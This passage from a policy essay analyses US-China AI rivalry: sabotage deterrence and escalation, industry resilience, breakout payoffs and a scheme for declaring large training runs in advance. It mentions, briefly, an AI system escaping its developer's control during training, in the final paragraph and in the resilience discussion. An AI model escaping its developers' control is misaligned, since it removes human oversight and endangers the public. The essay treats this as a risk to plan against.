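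The larger danger is escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and consider it especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. RAND has started to study this risk with a war game called Breakwater, in which players decide whether to slow a rival's programme with cyberattacks or military force. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) warns that such attacks could lead to armed conflict and catastrophic escalation. A regime that relied on sabotage might replace a risk from AI with a risk of nuclear war.

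*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient so that an attack on it achieves little, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. This conflicts directly with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Resilience also would not slow AI development, so it offers no protection against a developer losing control of its AI.

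Broader resilience could make a breakout less tempting. In the payoffs above, a successful cheater takes full control of advanced AI. If its rivals could protect their networks and forces well enough to keep a quarter of that control, the breakout would be worth 2.4 instead of 3.2. That is less than the pause is worth, so neither country would want to cheat even without monitoring. These defences would also be useful without an agreement.

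### Warning without a cap

Rivals that won't accept a limit might still agree to warn each other. War on the Rocks describes an arrangement in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Each could train whatever it liked, but a large undeclared run would be a violation. This arrangement would go further than the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September.

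National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that they couldn't alter without leaving traces. A jointly run office would compare those records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if the records didn't match. Other countries that host chips would eventually have to take part, since a company could otherwise move its run abroad.

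Suppose a government needs six months to prepare its defences against a new model, and the model takes four months to train. If the government learns of the model only when training ends, it is unprotected for six months. If it learns three months before training starts, it has seven months to prepare and is ready in time. Warning therefore helps most with harms that people can defend against once they know what is coming, such as attacks on software.

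A party has little reason to break such an agreement, because hiding a run that it could legally have declared gains it only secrecy. But the penalty is also small if it consists of losing the other side's warnings. A state would keep its word as long as it valued those warnings more than surprise. According to War on the Rocks, this is most likely when both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a short lead to last, and emergency efforts to catch up would be expensive. If a large lead could become permanent, the follower would welcome warning but the leader would have little reason to give it, so the arrangement would fail when a secret advance was most dangerous.

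Declarations also reveal more than the existence of a training run. A series of them can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of idle chips can show how reliable a country's computing industry is. Analysts can combine this with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and better AI systems may later help them learn more from the stored data. War on the Rocks therefore argues that AI tools that make cheating easier to detect can also make honest reporting riskier.

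Its remedy is to design the monitoring so that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, an office might learn only whether a run exceeded the threshold. It is still unknown whether this could work against a determined government. The problem should be somewhat easier than under a cap, because a state that can train openly has less reason to hide its largest runs.

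A warning doesn't make a dangerous training run safer. If a system escapes its developer's control during training, the warning may help a rival disconnect its own networks in time, but it can't prevent the escape. A government that learns of a rival's large run might also start its own sooner, with less testing.
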